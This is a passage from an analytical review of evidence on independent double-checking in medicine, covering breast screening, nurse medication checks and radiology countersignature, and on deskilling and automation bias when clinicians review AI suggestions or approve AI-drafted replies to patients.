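|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Recall all | 3.4% | 83% | 22% |
| Blinded | Arbitrate | 2.2% | 76% | 31% |
| Unblinded | Recall all | 2.8% | 76% | 23% |
| Unblinded | Arbitrate | 2.3% | 73% | 28% |

Blinded reading produced more disagreements between readers, and the programme found more cancers when it recalled every woman they disagreed about. Having a third radiologist arbitrate the disagreements lost most of that gain, but far fewer women were recalled. Blinded reading with arbitration found the same share of cancers as unblinded reading without it, with about a fifth fewer recalls. The arbitration figures are estimates, because the third radiologist was looking at old images and no woman's care depended on the decision.

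The two countries' results are not fully consistent. The Dutch drop from 83% to 76% suggests that unblinded readers there deferred to a colleague who saw nothing wrong, but the English data show no sign of this. Perhaps readers find it easier to contradict a colleague in England, where an arbitrator will look at the case, than in the Dutch programme, where one reader's objection is enough to send a woman to hospital.

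### Double checks by nurses

A nurse's double check looks more like signing off on an AI draft, because the second nurse usually sees finished work. One nurse prepares a dose and a colleague must confirm it before the patient receives it. Many hospital policies require this check to be independent, but the second nurse is primed with the expected answer as soon as the first says "this is 5 mg of morphine, can you check it?"

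*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) describes a 2016 study at a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most medicines. It set out each nurse's role in a flow chart and barred the nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check. The observers recorded what the nurses did, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared these records with the patients' charts.

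Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for only 1.0% (36 doses). They skipped or did not complete the check for the other 6.5%. An audit that counted signatures would have shown high compliance, even though nurses almost never did the independent check that the policy described.

The primed checks had no measurable benefit. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the study counted any departure, except in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. If the second nurse had caught a third of the errors, the rate would have fallen from 71 to about 47 per 100. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double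 check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher.

The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and the study did not assign checks at random. The observers classed a check as primed if the nurses shared information at any one step, so the category covers anything from a passing remark to a full statement of the answer. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence would have helped.

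In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses caught none of the 29 errors that were already present when they began the double check. In 14 of these cases, they checked the step that was wrong and passed it. With 29 misses in a row, the true catch rate in that setting is unlikely to be above 10%. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff looked for planted hazards and gave an opioid, participants typically carried out only one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, which was the most commonly completed item.

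Westbrook and colleagues also describe a trial that randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. This is the most encouraging result for double checks, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. In some pairs, the checking nurse falsely reassured a colleague who had doubts.

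### Checks that nurses chose to make

The Sydney hospital did not require a second check for some lower-risk medicines, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses still asked for one for 416 of 1,577 such doses. Doses with a voluntary check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors.

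Independence cannot explain this, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent. A voluntary check may work better because the nurse has a specific doubt. A nurse who says "I'm not sure I've converted this correctly" directs a colleague to the step most likely to be wrong, whereas a colleague doing the fortieth compulsory check of a shift has no particular step to focus on. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a voluntary check, which fits this explanation.

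But selection could also explain it. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not doing something else, and after 6 pm. A nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to measure the dose properly, and might have made fewer errors even without a check. Nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful. Nurses asked for more checks on medicines not taken by mouth, and it may be harder to get the dose wrong with an inhaler than with a syrup. The researchers adjusted for 13 recorded characteristics, but they could not record how careful or unsure a nurse was.

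Selection could also have hidden part of a real benefit. If nurses ask for checks on the doses they find hardest, the checked doses would have contained more errors to begin with. Only a trial could separate these effects, for example one in which a colleague grants or refuses each voluntary request at random. A children's hospital would have good reason not to refuse checks that nurses ask for.

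*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm when an error occurs, had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked all drugs. Units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so units with many errors, or with better reporting of them, probably introduced checks for their riskiest drugs.

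### What the reviews found

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) is a systematic review of 13 studies, three of which the reviewers rated as good quality. One of these three found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

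*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why nurses skip or shorten the checks. Across 14 studies, the main reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some junior nurses did not like to ask a senior nurse, for fear of being a nuisance or seeming to doubt the senior nurse's competence. In one British children's hospital, nurses carried out most steps of the check more than 90% of the time, but they independently checked dose calculations, the step a second person can most easily work out from scratch, less than a third of the time.

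Attempts to improve adherence had mixed results:

- An American rehabilitation hospital introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign, and recorded checks of insulin doses rose from 35% to 72%.
- An American children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into its routine before a procedure. The share of cases with a check rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before the drug reached a patient.
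- A neonatal unit in Malaysia retrained its nurses and gave them a written procedure. Observers then saw second checks of dose calculations fall from 79% to 5%, mainly because there was no second nurse available.

The sticker result shows only that more nurses signed. The pump result is more informative because it includes errors caught, but we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many errors the check missed. The Malaysian result suggests that a clearer rule does little on a ward that lacks the staff to follow it.

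Zhao and colleagues recommend truly independent checks, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues for the claim that these detect more dosing errors than primed checks. But they also report that no study in that review compared error rates by type of check. The case for independent checks by nurses therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on evidence from other fields, such as breast screening.

### What independence buys

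*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what blinded readers add. It reports the paired decisions of blinded readers for 401,682 women in England, and which women were diagnosed with cancer at that screen, at the next one or in between. We can calculate from its tables how often the second reader corrected each kind of mistake by the first.

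The second reader disagreed with 45% of the first reader's recalls of women without cancer, but only 7% of the recalls of women with cancer. Disagreement over a recall is therefore a strong sign that the recall is false, so it makes sense to send these cases to an arbitrator. English centres would lose this signal when an unblinded second reader goes along with the first.

Independent second reading did much less for missed cancers. When the first reader passed a woman with cancer, the second reader recalled her only 13% of the time. That understates what a second reader can do, because many of these cancers were found only at the next screen, about three years later, and may not have been visible earlier. The Dutch figure of about a third, which counts only cancers that appeared within two years, is probably fairer, but it still means that the second reader missed most of the cancers the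 first had missed.

An independent check also needs a procedure that keeps the second checker from learning the first one's decision. The screening software can hide that decision with a single setting. At the Sydney hospital, two nurses stood side by side with the same syringe, and their checks were independent only if neither mentioned what was in it. Despite clear instructions, this policy failed 99 times in 100.

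The costs also differ. Coolen and colleagues put radiologists' reading at less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a Dutch screening examination, so a second reading adds little to the total. In Sydney, each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. These checks, almost all of them primed, took up about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital, or A$2.7 million a year.

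For the doctor who approves AI-drafted replies, an independent check would mean deciding, before he sees the draft, whether the patient can take ibuprofen. The software could enforce this by hiding the draft until he enters his answer. It would then have to flag any disagreement and leave him time to resolve it. But he would need to open the medication list and think the question through, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save him.

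## Countersignature by seniors and specialists

Hiding the first reader's decision doesn't prevent errors that both readers tend to make. A countersignature may help with those, because the countersigner should know more than the person who did the work. The best evidence on what that knowledge adds comes from radiology. In many hospitals, trainee doctors report scans overnight, and a consultant (a fully qualified specialist) checks their reports the next morning.

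### Checking overnight scan reports

At Nottingham University Hospitals in England, the trainee on call writes a provisional report on each emergency CT or MRI scan, and the doctors on duty use it to treat the patient. In the morning, a consultant reviews the report and corrects it if necessary. If a correction would change the patient's treatment, the hospital's alert process passes it to the clinical team.

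Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, counted these corrections over three weeks in 2022, when 11 trainees reported 993 scans and 48 consultants reviewed them. The consultants disagreed with 144 reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%), the difference could have altered the patient's management, and in 18 of those it might have affected the long-term outcome. Of the 56 cases, 45 were oversights, where the trainee had not mentioned the finding, and in the other 11 the trainee had seen it but misjudged it.

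This is a primed check, because the consultant is correcting an existing report. It also comes after the provisional report has taken effect overnight, so the consultant can only limit how long an error lasts.

A senior's correction may help less if it comes late. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) followed 686 patients whom a Seoul hospital had sent home from its emergency department and then contacted because a senior radiologist disagreed with the trainee's report. Of these, 147 needed admission and 41 had an adverse outcome, which was a delayed operation in all but one case. The odds of admission were 65% higher when the senior's report came more than nine hours after the trainee's. The delay may have let some patients get worse, but the scans that wait longest may also differ in other ways.

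Other hospitals have reported similar or lower rates of disagreement. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports that consultants at a hospital in Pondicherry, India, disagreed with 14% of trainees' reports on 1,250 CT scans, and that 6% of the reports had a clinically significant discrepancy. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* (Yang, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found discrepancies in 5.6% of 1,132 patients at a South Korean hospital, and important ones in 2.6%. The trainees there were answering specific questions that clinicians had phoned in, which gave a reviewer less to disagree with than a full report would. But the errors still delayed surgery or another procedure for 33 of the 64 patients with a discrepancy.

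In Seoul, the rate was 0.4%, or 759 cases among 171,419 emergency patients. Son and colleagues counted only patients whom the hospital had sent home and then had to contact again, which left out corrections made while the patient was still on a ward. The thirtyfold difference from Nottingham therefore doesn't mean that the trainees in Seoul were thirty times better.

It is unclear how much the trainee's experience matters. In Nottingham, the discrepancy rate was 12.7% for the most junior trainees and 14.4% for the most senior, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seniors may also have taken the harder scans. In Pondicherry, the rate fell from 18% for first-year trainees to 7% for third-years, but the yearly figures include only 152 of the 175 discrepancies, which makes the trend less certain. In the South Korean series, first-years had fewer discrepancies than second-years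 (5% against 8%), perhaps because senior trainees helped them with 77 of their 187 cases. A senior who helps before the report goes out can prevent an error that a countersignature would only correct the next day.

### Specialists re-reading other radiologists' scans

Trainees' reports are an easy test for a reviewer because nearly any consultant knows more than the trainee. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies in which the first reader was already qualified. They excluded studies of only screening or trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. Reviewers generally changed few reports when their training was similar to the first reader's, and more when they were sub-specialists, who concentrate on one part of the body or one group of patients.

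The range is wide even among studies in which a sub-specialist did the second reading:

| Scans re-read by a sub-specialist | Number of cases | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency head CT | 1,081 | 0.4% clinically significant |
| X-rays of children's limbs | 3,865 | 2.7% missed or wrongly reported findings |
| Neurological scans, US second opinions | 4,534 | 7.7% clinically important |
| Neurological scans, UK second opinions | 506 | 13% major |
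| Scans of children referred to a children's hospital | 773 | 22% major |

The first, third and fourth rows all involve neuroradiologists, so the reviewer's knowledge cannot explain why the rates differ by a factor of twenty or more. The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Emergency departments order head scans for many people who turn out to have nothing wrong, and a normal scan leaves little to disagree about. Doctors usually ask for a second opinion when a patient has a complicated illness or the first report does not fit the symptoms. The children in the last row had been referred to a specialist hospital, so they were probably sicker than average. A hospital that sent every child's X-ray to a specialist would probably find a rate below 22%.

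The number of errors a second reader catches also depends on what counts as an error. In an American series of scans for abdominal and pelvic injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the first reports, but care changed for only 2.3% of patients.

Two of the studies in the review do a little better at separating the effect of reviewers' knowledge from the effect of which cases they review. In the first, specialists checked CT reports that non-specialists had written after hours. Primary members of the hospital's abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 reports, while secondary members found them in 2.0% of 561. Both groups checked the same kind of work, so the gap probably has something to do with the reviewers, although nothing in the review indicates that the hospital assigned the reports at random.

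In the second study, Norwegian radiologists chose which of their own abdominal scans a colleague should check, much as the Sydney nurses chose when to ask for a check. Colleagues made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 reports. These changes were less frequent when an abdominal radiologist read the scan first, and more frequent when one read it second. If the specialists were right, their knowledge helped them both to avoid errors and to find other people's.

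Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that Norwegian radiology departments spent 20–25% of their working hours double reading a third of all examinations. They suggest it may be more efficient to have sub-specialists read the scans in the first place, and to keep systematic double reading for selected high-risk examinations. Even small departments could do this, since hospitals can easily send digital images to one another.

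### When a discrepancy is an error

The figures so far show how often reviewers changed something, not how often they were right. Like an override rate, a discrepancy rate can be the same for very different reviewers, because it equals e·d + (1−e)·f, where e is now the share of first reports that are wrong.

For example, suppose Nottingham's trainees made errors in 10% of their reports. If consultants caught all of them and wrongly changed 5% of the sound reports, the discrepancy rate would be 14.5%. It would also be about 14.5% if the trainees made errors in 20% of their reports and the consultants caught only half of them while wrongly changing about 6% of the sound reports. The final reports would contain the errors that the consultants introduced in both cases, but in the second they would also contain half of the trainees' errors.

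Dean and colleagues treated the consultant's view as correct, and a single trainee from outside the study group graded how serious each discrepancy was. Two years later, the researchers reviewed the records of the patients with discrepancies and found no documented harm. This is reassuring about the errors that consultants corrected, but if a trainee and a consultant both missed a tumour, there was no discrepancy and nobody checked that patient's records.

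To find out which reader was right, researchers need independent evidence, such as a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness. Two of the second-opinion studies in Geijer and Geijer's review had such evidence for some patients. The second reading was more accurate than the first in 84% of the American neurological scans that had a reference standard, and in 90% of the referred children's cases where the final diagnosis was known. Specialists were usually right to overrule the first reader, at least in these patients. But in the remaining 16% and 10% of cases the second reading was no better, and it may have left some of those patients worse off. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis are more likely to have had surgery or a biopsy, so the figures may not apply to milder cases.

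Many other studies had no such standard. Geijer and Geijer warn that they often treated the sub-specialist's reading as the correct answer, which makes every disagreement look like an error by the first reader. Specialists make mistakes too. In a study of 398 abdominal scans, the sub-specialist found discrepancies of high or medium clinical impact in 12.5% of the original reports, but the sub-specialist's own reports had medium-impact discrepancies in 2% of cases.

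An outside standard can also show whether adding a second reader improves the ability to tell disease from health or just makes an alarm more likely. In a study of breast MRI, two readers of similar standing together found 91% of the disease, compared with 80% for one reader, but false alarms rose from 12% to 19%. Signal detection theory's measure of the ability to tell disease from health (d′) rose only from 2.0 to 2.2, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for calling something abnormal.

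In another study, a thoracic radiologist re-read chest scans of 841 patients with colorectal cancer to classify doubtful spots on their lungs. The first readers had correctly identified 74% of the positive cases and 99% of the negative ones, while the thoracic radiologist identified 92% and 100%. The specialist made fewer errors of both kinds, which a change in the threshold for calling a case positive could not do. The 92% suggests that the readings were not judged against the specialist's, since the specialist would then have scored 100%.

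### Signing other clinicians' charts

A radiologist who countersigns a trainee's report can look at the same images, but physicians in the United States commonly countersign charts written by physician assistants and nurse practitioners without being able to review the same evidence. These clinicians examine patients, make diagnoses and prescribe drugs. The rules on when a physician must sign vary by state and employer, and some require a signature on only a sample of charts.

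The physician often signs after the patient has gone home, and sees only what the first clinician wrote down. If a nurse practitioner prescribes a drug that interacts with another one on the chart, the physician can catch the error. But if the nurse practitioner never asked about chest pain, the chart may describe a healthy patient, and the physician's greater knowledge doesn't help much. If the physician signs only a sample of charts, the review doesn't protect the other patients.

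There is little direct evidence on whether these signatures catch errors. Researchers have often compared the outcomes of patients treated by nurse practitioners and by physicians, but that comparison measures how good the first clinician is, not what a signature adds. A more useful study would compare similar clinics with and without a countersignature requirement, or insert errors into charts and count how many the signing physicians found.

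Professional associations have filled some of this gap with statements, but they are parties to the dispute, and their members' independence and income depend partly on the outcome. The American Academy of Physician Associates, which represents physician assistants, wants individual practices rather than state law to decide whether a physician must sign. The American Medical Association defends physician supervision. Either side may be right, but their statements can't replace a measurement of how many errors countersignature catches.

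### Competence as recent practice

Seniority is only a rough guide to competence, because a senior doctor may not have done a particular task for years, so some services look at recent practice instead. The English breast screening programme requires all its readers, not just its arbitrators, to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

The minimum makes sense because cancer is rare in screening. At the English detection rate of just under 0.9%, someone who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year will see about 44 detectable cancers, or nearly one a week. Someone who reads 500 will see four or five, which is very little practice at recognising cancer. But a minimum volume only ensures exposure. It doesn't measure how many cancers the reader catches, and a reader who never learns the outcome of past cases could keep repeating the same mistake.

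AI complicates such rules because a doctor can now handle many cases with a computer doing part of the looking. If that weakens the doctor's own detection skills, the doctor may get worse at catching the AI's errors even as their case count rises.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the camera moves.

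*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 after it at each centre while the doctors got used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

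Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the AI was off, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to an aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors lost the habit of searching thoroughly more than any knowledge, and the habit might come back quickly.

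But other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped show whether they were rushed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops, as would happen if their early results had been partly luck.

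The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, higher than on the days without AI but lower than before AI was introduced, although the second difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had become less thorough even when using AI. Or perhaps there were fewer adenomas to find in the second period, in which case AI did not cause the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes findings from designs like this one as signals that need testing.

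Budzyń and colleagues also point out that if a trial compares doctors with and without AI after they have all been using it, AI gets credit for making up a loss that it may have caused. In the Polish centres, results with AI were 3 percentage points better than results without it over the same period, but 3 points worse than before AI was introduced.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

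| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting. By the final phase they had many more months of practice, which could have hidden a small loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced doctors, who are most similar to the Polish group, the result is compatible with anything between a drop to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

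The Norwegian trial also measured doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose the habit of searching for themselves.

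A three-year study at a single centre is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors also continued to do some examinations without AI after AI was introduced. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, Okumura and colleagues found no decline in performance in those examinations. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years could have masked an effect of the AI.

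The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers both acquiring and maintaining competence with AI. Hospitals could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as in the Polish trial. Doctors would keep practising without help, and the hospital could check whether their unaided detection rate had fallen. However, patients examined on those days would miss any benefit the AI provides.

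## Clinicians who see the AI's answer first

A doctor who knows a subject well can still make a mistake because of the AI's answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI raised no alarm.

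The doctor with the full inbox could make either kind of error. If the draft tells the patient on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen and he sends it, he makes a commission error. If she also mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and he sends a draft that ignores them without telling her to get urgent care, he makes an omission error. He could catch the bad advice by checking each sentence of the draft, but to notice the missing warning he would have to go back to her message and ask what a good reply would contain.

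### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on following wrong advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

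| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Nobody in the experiment rated mammograms without AI suggestions, so the inexperienced readers' 80% is their accuracy with correct help. The 60-point gap between that and their 20% accuracy with wrong suggestions combines the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, in unknown proportions. If these readers would have scored 50% on their own, correct suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones removed 30. People often describe the results as a fall from 80% to 20%, which makes it sound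 as if the AI took away all 60 points.

The figures are more useful for judging whether readers could tell good suggestions from bad. Inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and reached the right category after about 20% of the wrong ones, which is very close to a rubber stamp. They may have done slightly better, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong category. The very experienced readers departed from 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 45% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

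The experiment is good evidence that radiologists of all levels can follow bad advice, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they do so at work. A real product would be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and a real reading has consequences for a patient.

Some of this may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as either an AI system's or a human expert's. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The unblinded second readers in English breast screening, who agreed with more of their colleagues' recalls, may also have been swayed by another person's judgement.

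Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study that offers a better comparison for omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (here, the share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the same people read the same cases both ways, the drop does measure harm from the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so readers in an ordinary clinic would see such cases much less often.

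### Where experience protects

Experience helped only partly in the mammography experiment, but it seemed to protect radiologists completely in a study of brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans both with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. With the program, they looked at its marks before the original images. It had marked at least one harmless spot in half of the scans.

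The three least experienced readers were certain that the harmless spot was not an aneurysm in 63% of their readings without the program, but in only 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these spots 21 times with the program and 9 times without it. The three moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three specialist neuroradiologists stayed at 63%.

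With only three specialists and 30 readings, the study could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. Still, there are reasons to expect specialists to do better here than with BI-RADS categories.

A specialist can examine the one spot the program marks and recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up the whole examination. The simulated mammography system displayed a heatmap, but knowing where to look doesn't establish which category is right, and the researchers counted only the exact category as correct. Experienced radiologists can reasonably hesitate between neighbouring categories, and a suggestion may then influence their choice.

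The type of error also differed, since the aneurysm study tested only false alarms. In the mammography experiment too, very experienced readers were much better than inexperienced ones at resisting suggestions that were too high, with an average bias score of 1.2 against 4.0. So experience may protect against false alarms better than against false reassurance. The aneurysm readers might have been vulnerable to false reassurance, since many of them showed little concern about what the program might miss and trusted that its makers had tuned it to find nearly everything.

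In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right management 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, whom the study called "advanced" although they were still trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

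The task must matter as well, because it would be odd if a fourth-year resident were harder to mislead than a radiologist with 15 years' experience. These cases were written reports that already described the findings, so a resident who knew the rules could work out the answer without interpreting an image. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents noticed. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the junior residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

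Expertise therefore seems to protect people when it lets them reach a confident answer from the evidence in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise cites evidence that people defer more to an AI answer as it becomes harder to verify. A doctor who has the medication list can easily verify the ibuprofen error. It is harder to judge from a message whether a sore knee can wait two weeks for an appointment, so he is more likely to go along with the draft.

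Fear of blame can also keep an expert from acting on a correct judgment. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

### Doctors trained to use AI

The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, and many organisations train staff for the same reason. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

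Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors could see the original recommendations. The other half could see versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in.

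Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of the faulty advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the sound cases, they would have scored about 62% on the faulty ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on the doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

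In the trial, bad AI recommendations had a large effect even on doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation. All 44 doctors had taken the course, so we don't know whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. No group worked without AI either, so we can't tell whether doctors who received three bad recommendations and three good ones did worse than they would have done alone.

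### Approving drafted replies

All these clinicians were making a diagnosis or a rating with an AI suggestion beside them. Biro and colleagues came closer to testing sign-off itself in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit and send the drafts. Four drafts contained serious errors.

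Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

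In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with a reply about a sick child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in.

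In the clot and ketoacidosis cases, the doctors more likely lacked time or independent judgment than evidence or knowledge. The evidence was in the patients' messages, which they could read, and primary care doctors should know the warning signs of both conditions. A doctor who reads the mother's message alone may think of diabetes, but one who reads it along with a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses already has an explanation for the vomiting. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

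But the simulation can't confirm this, because every doctor worked from drafts. Some might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The catch rate of one-third also needs to be reported alongside the rate at which doctors wrongly rejected the 14 sound drafts.

The doctors had missed most of the serious errors in the drafts, yet after the test 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A clinic that asked these doctors whether the tool worked would have got a reassuring answer.

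Doctors using such tools in practice do edit drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a large study of a working patient portal, reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can give doctors more editing to do. But as the simulation showed, a doctor can edit a draft without fixing what is wrong with it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial in real care, found no sign that doctors were copying AI text. A computer classifier could barely distinguish clinical notes from consultations with the chatbot's help from those without it. This suggests that what happens in simulations may not always happen in real care. However, doctors still have to compose a clinical note, while they can approve a drafted reply with one click.

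### Trials in which AI helped

The evidence in favour of AI support comes from much larger studies with real patients. The most important is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

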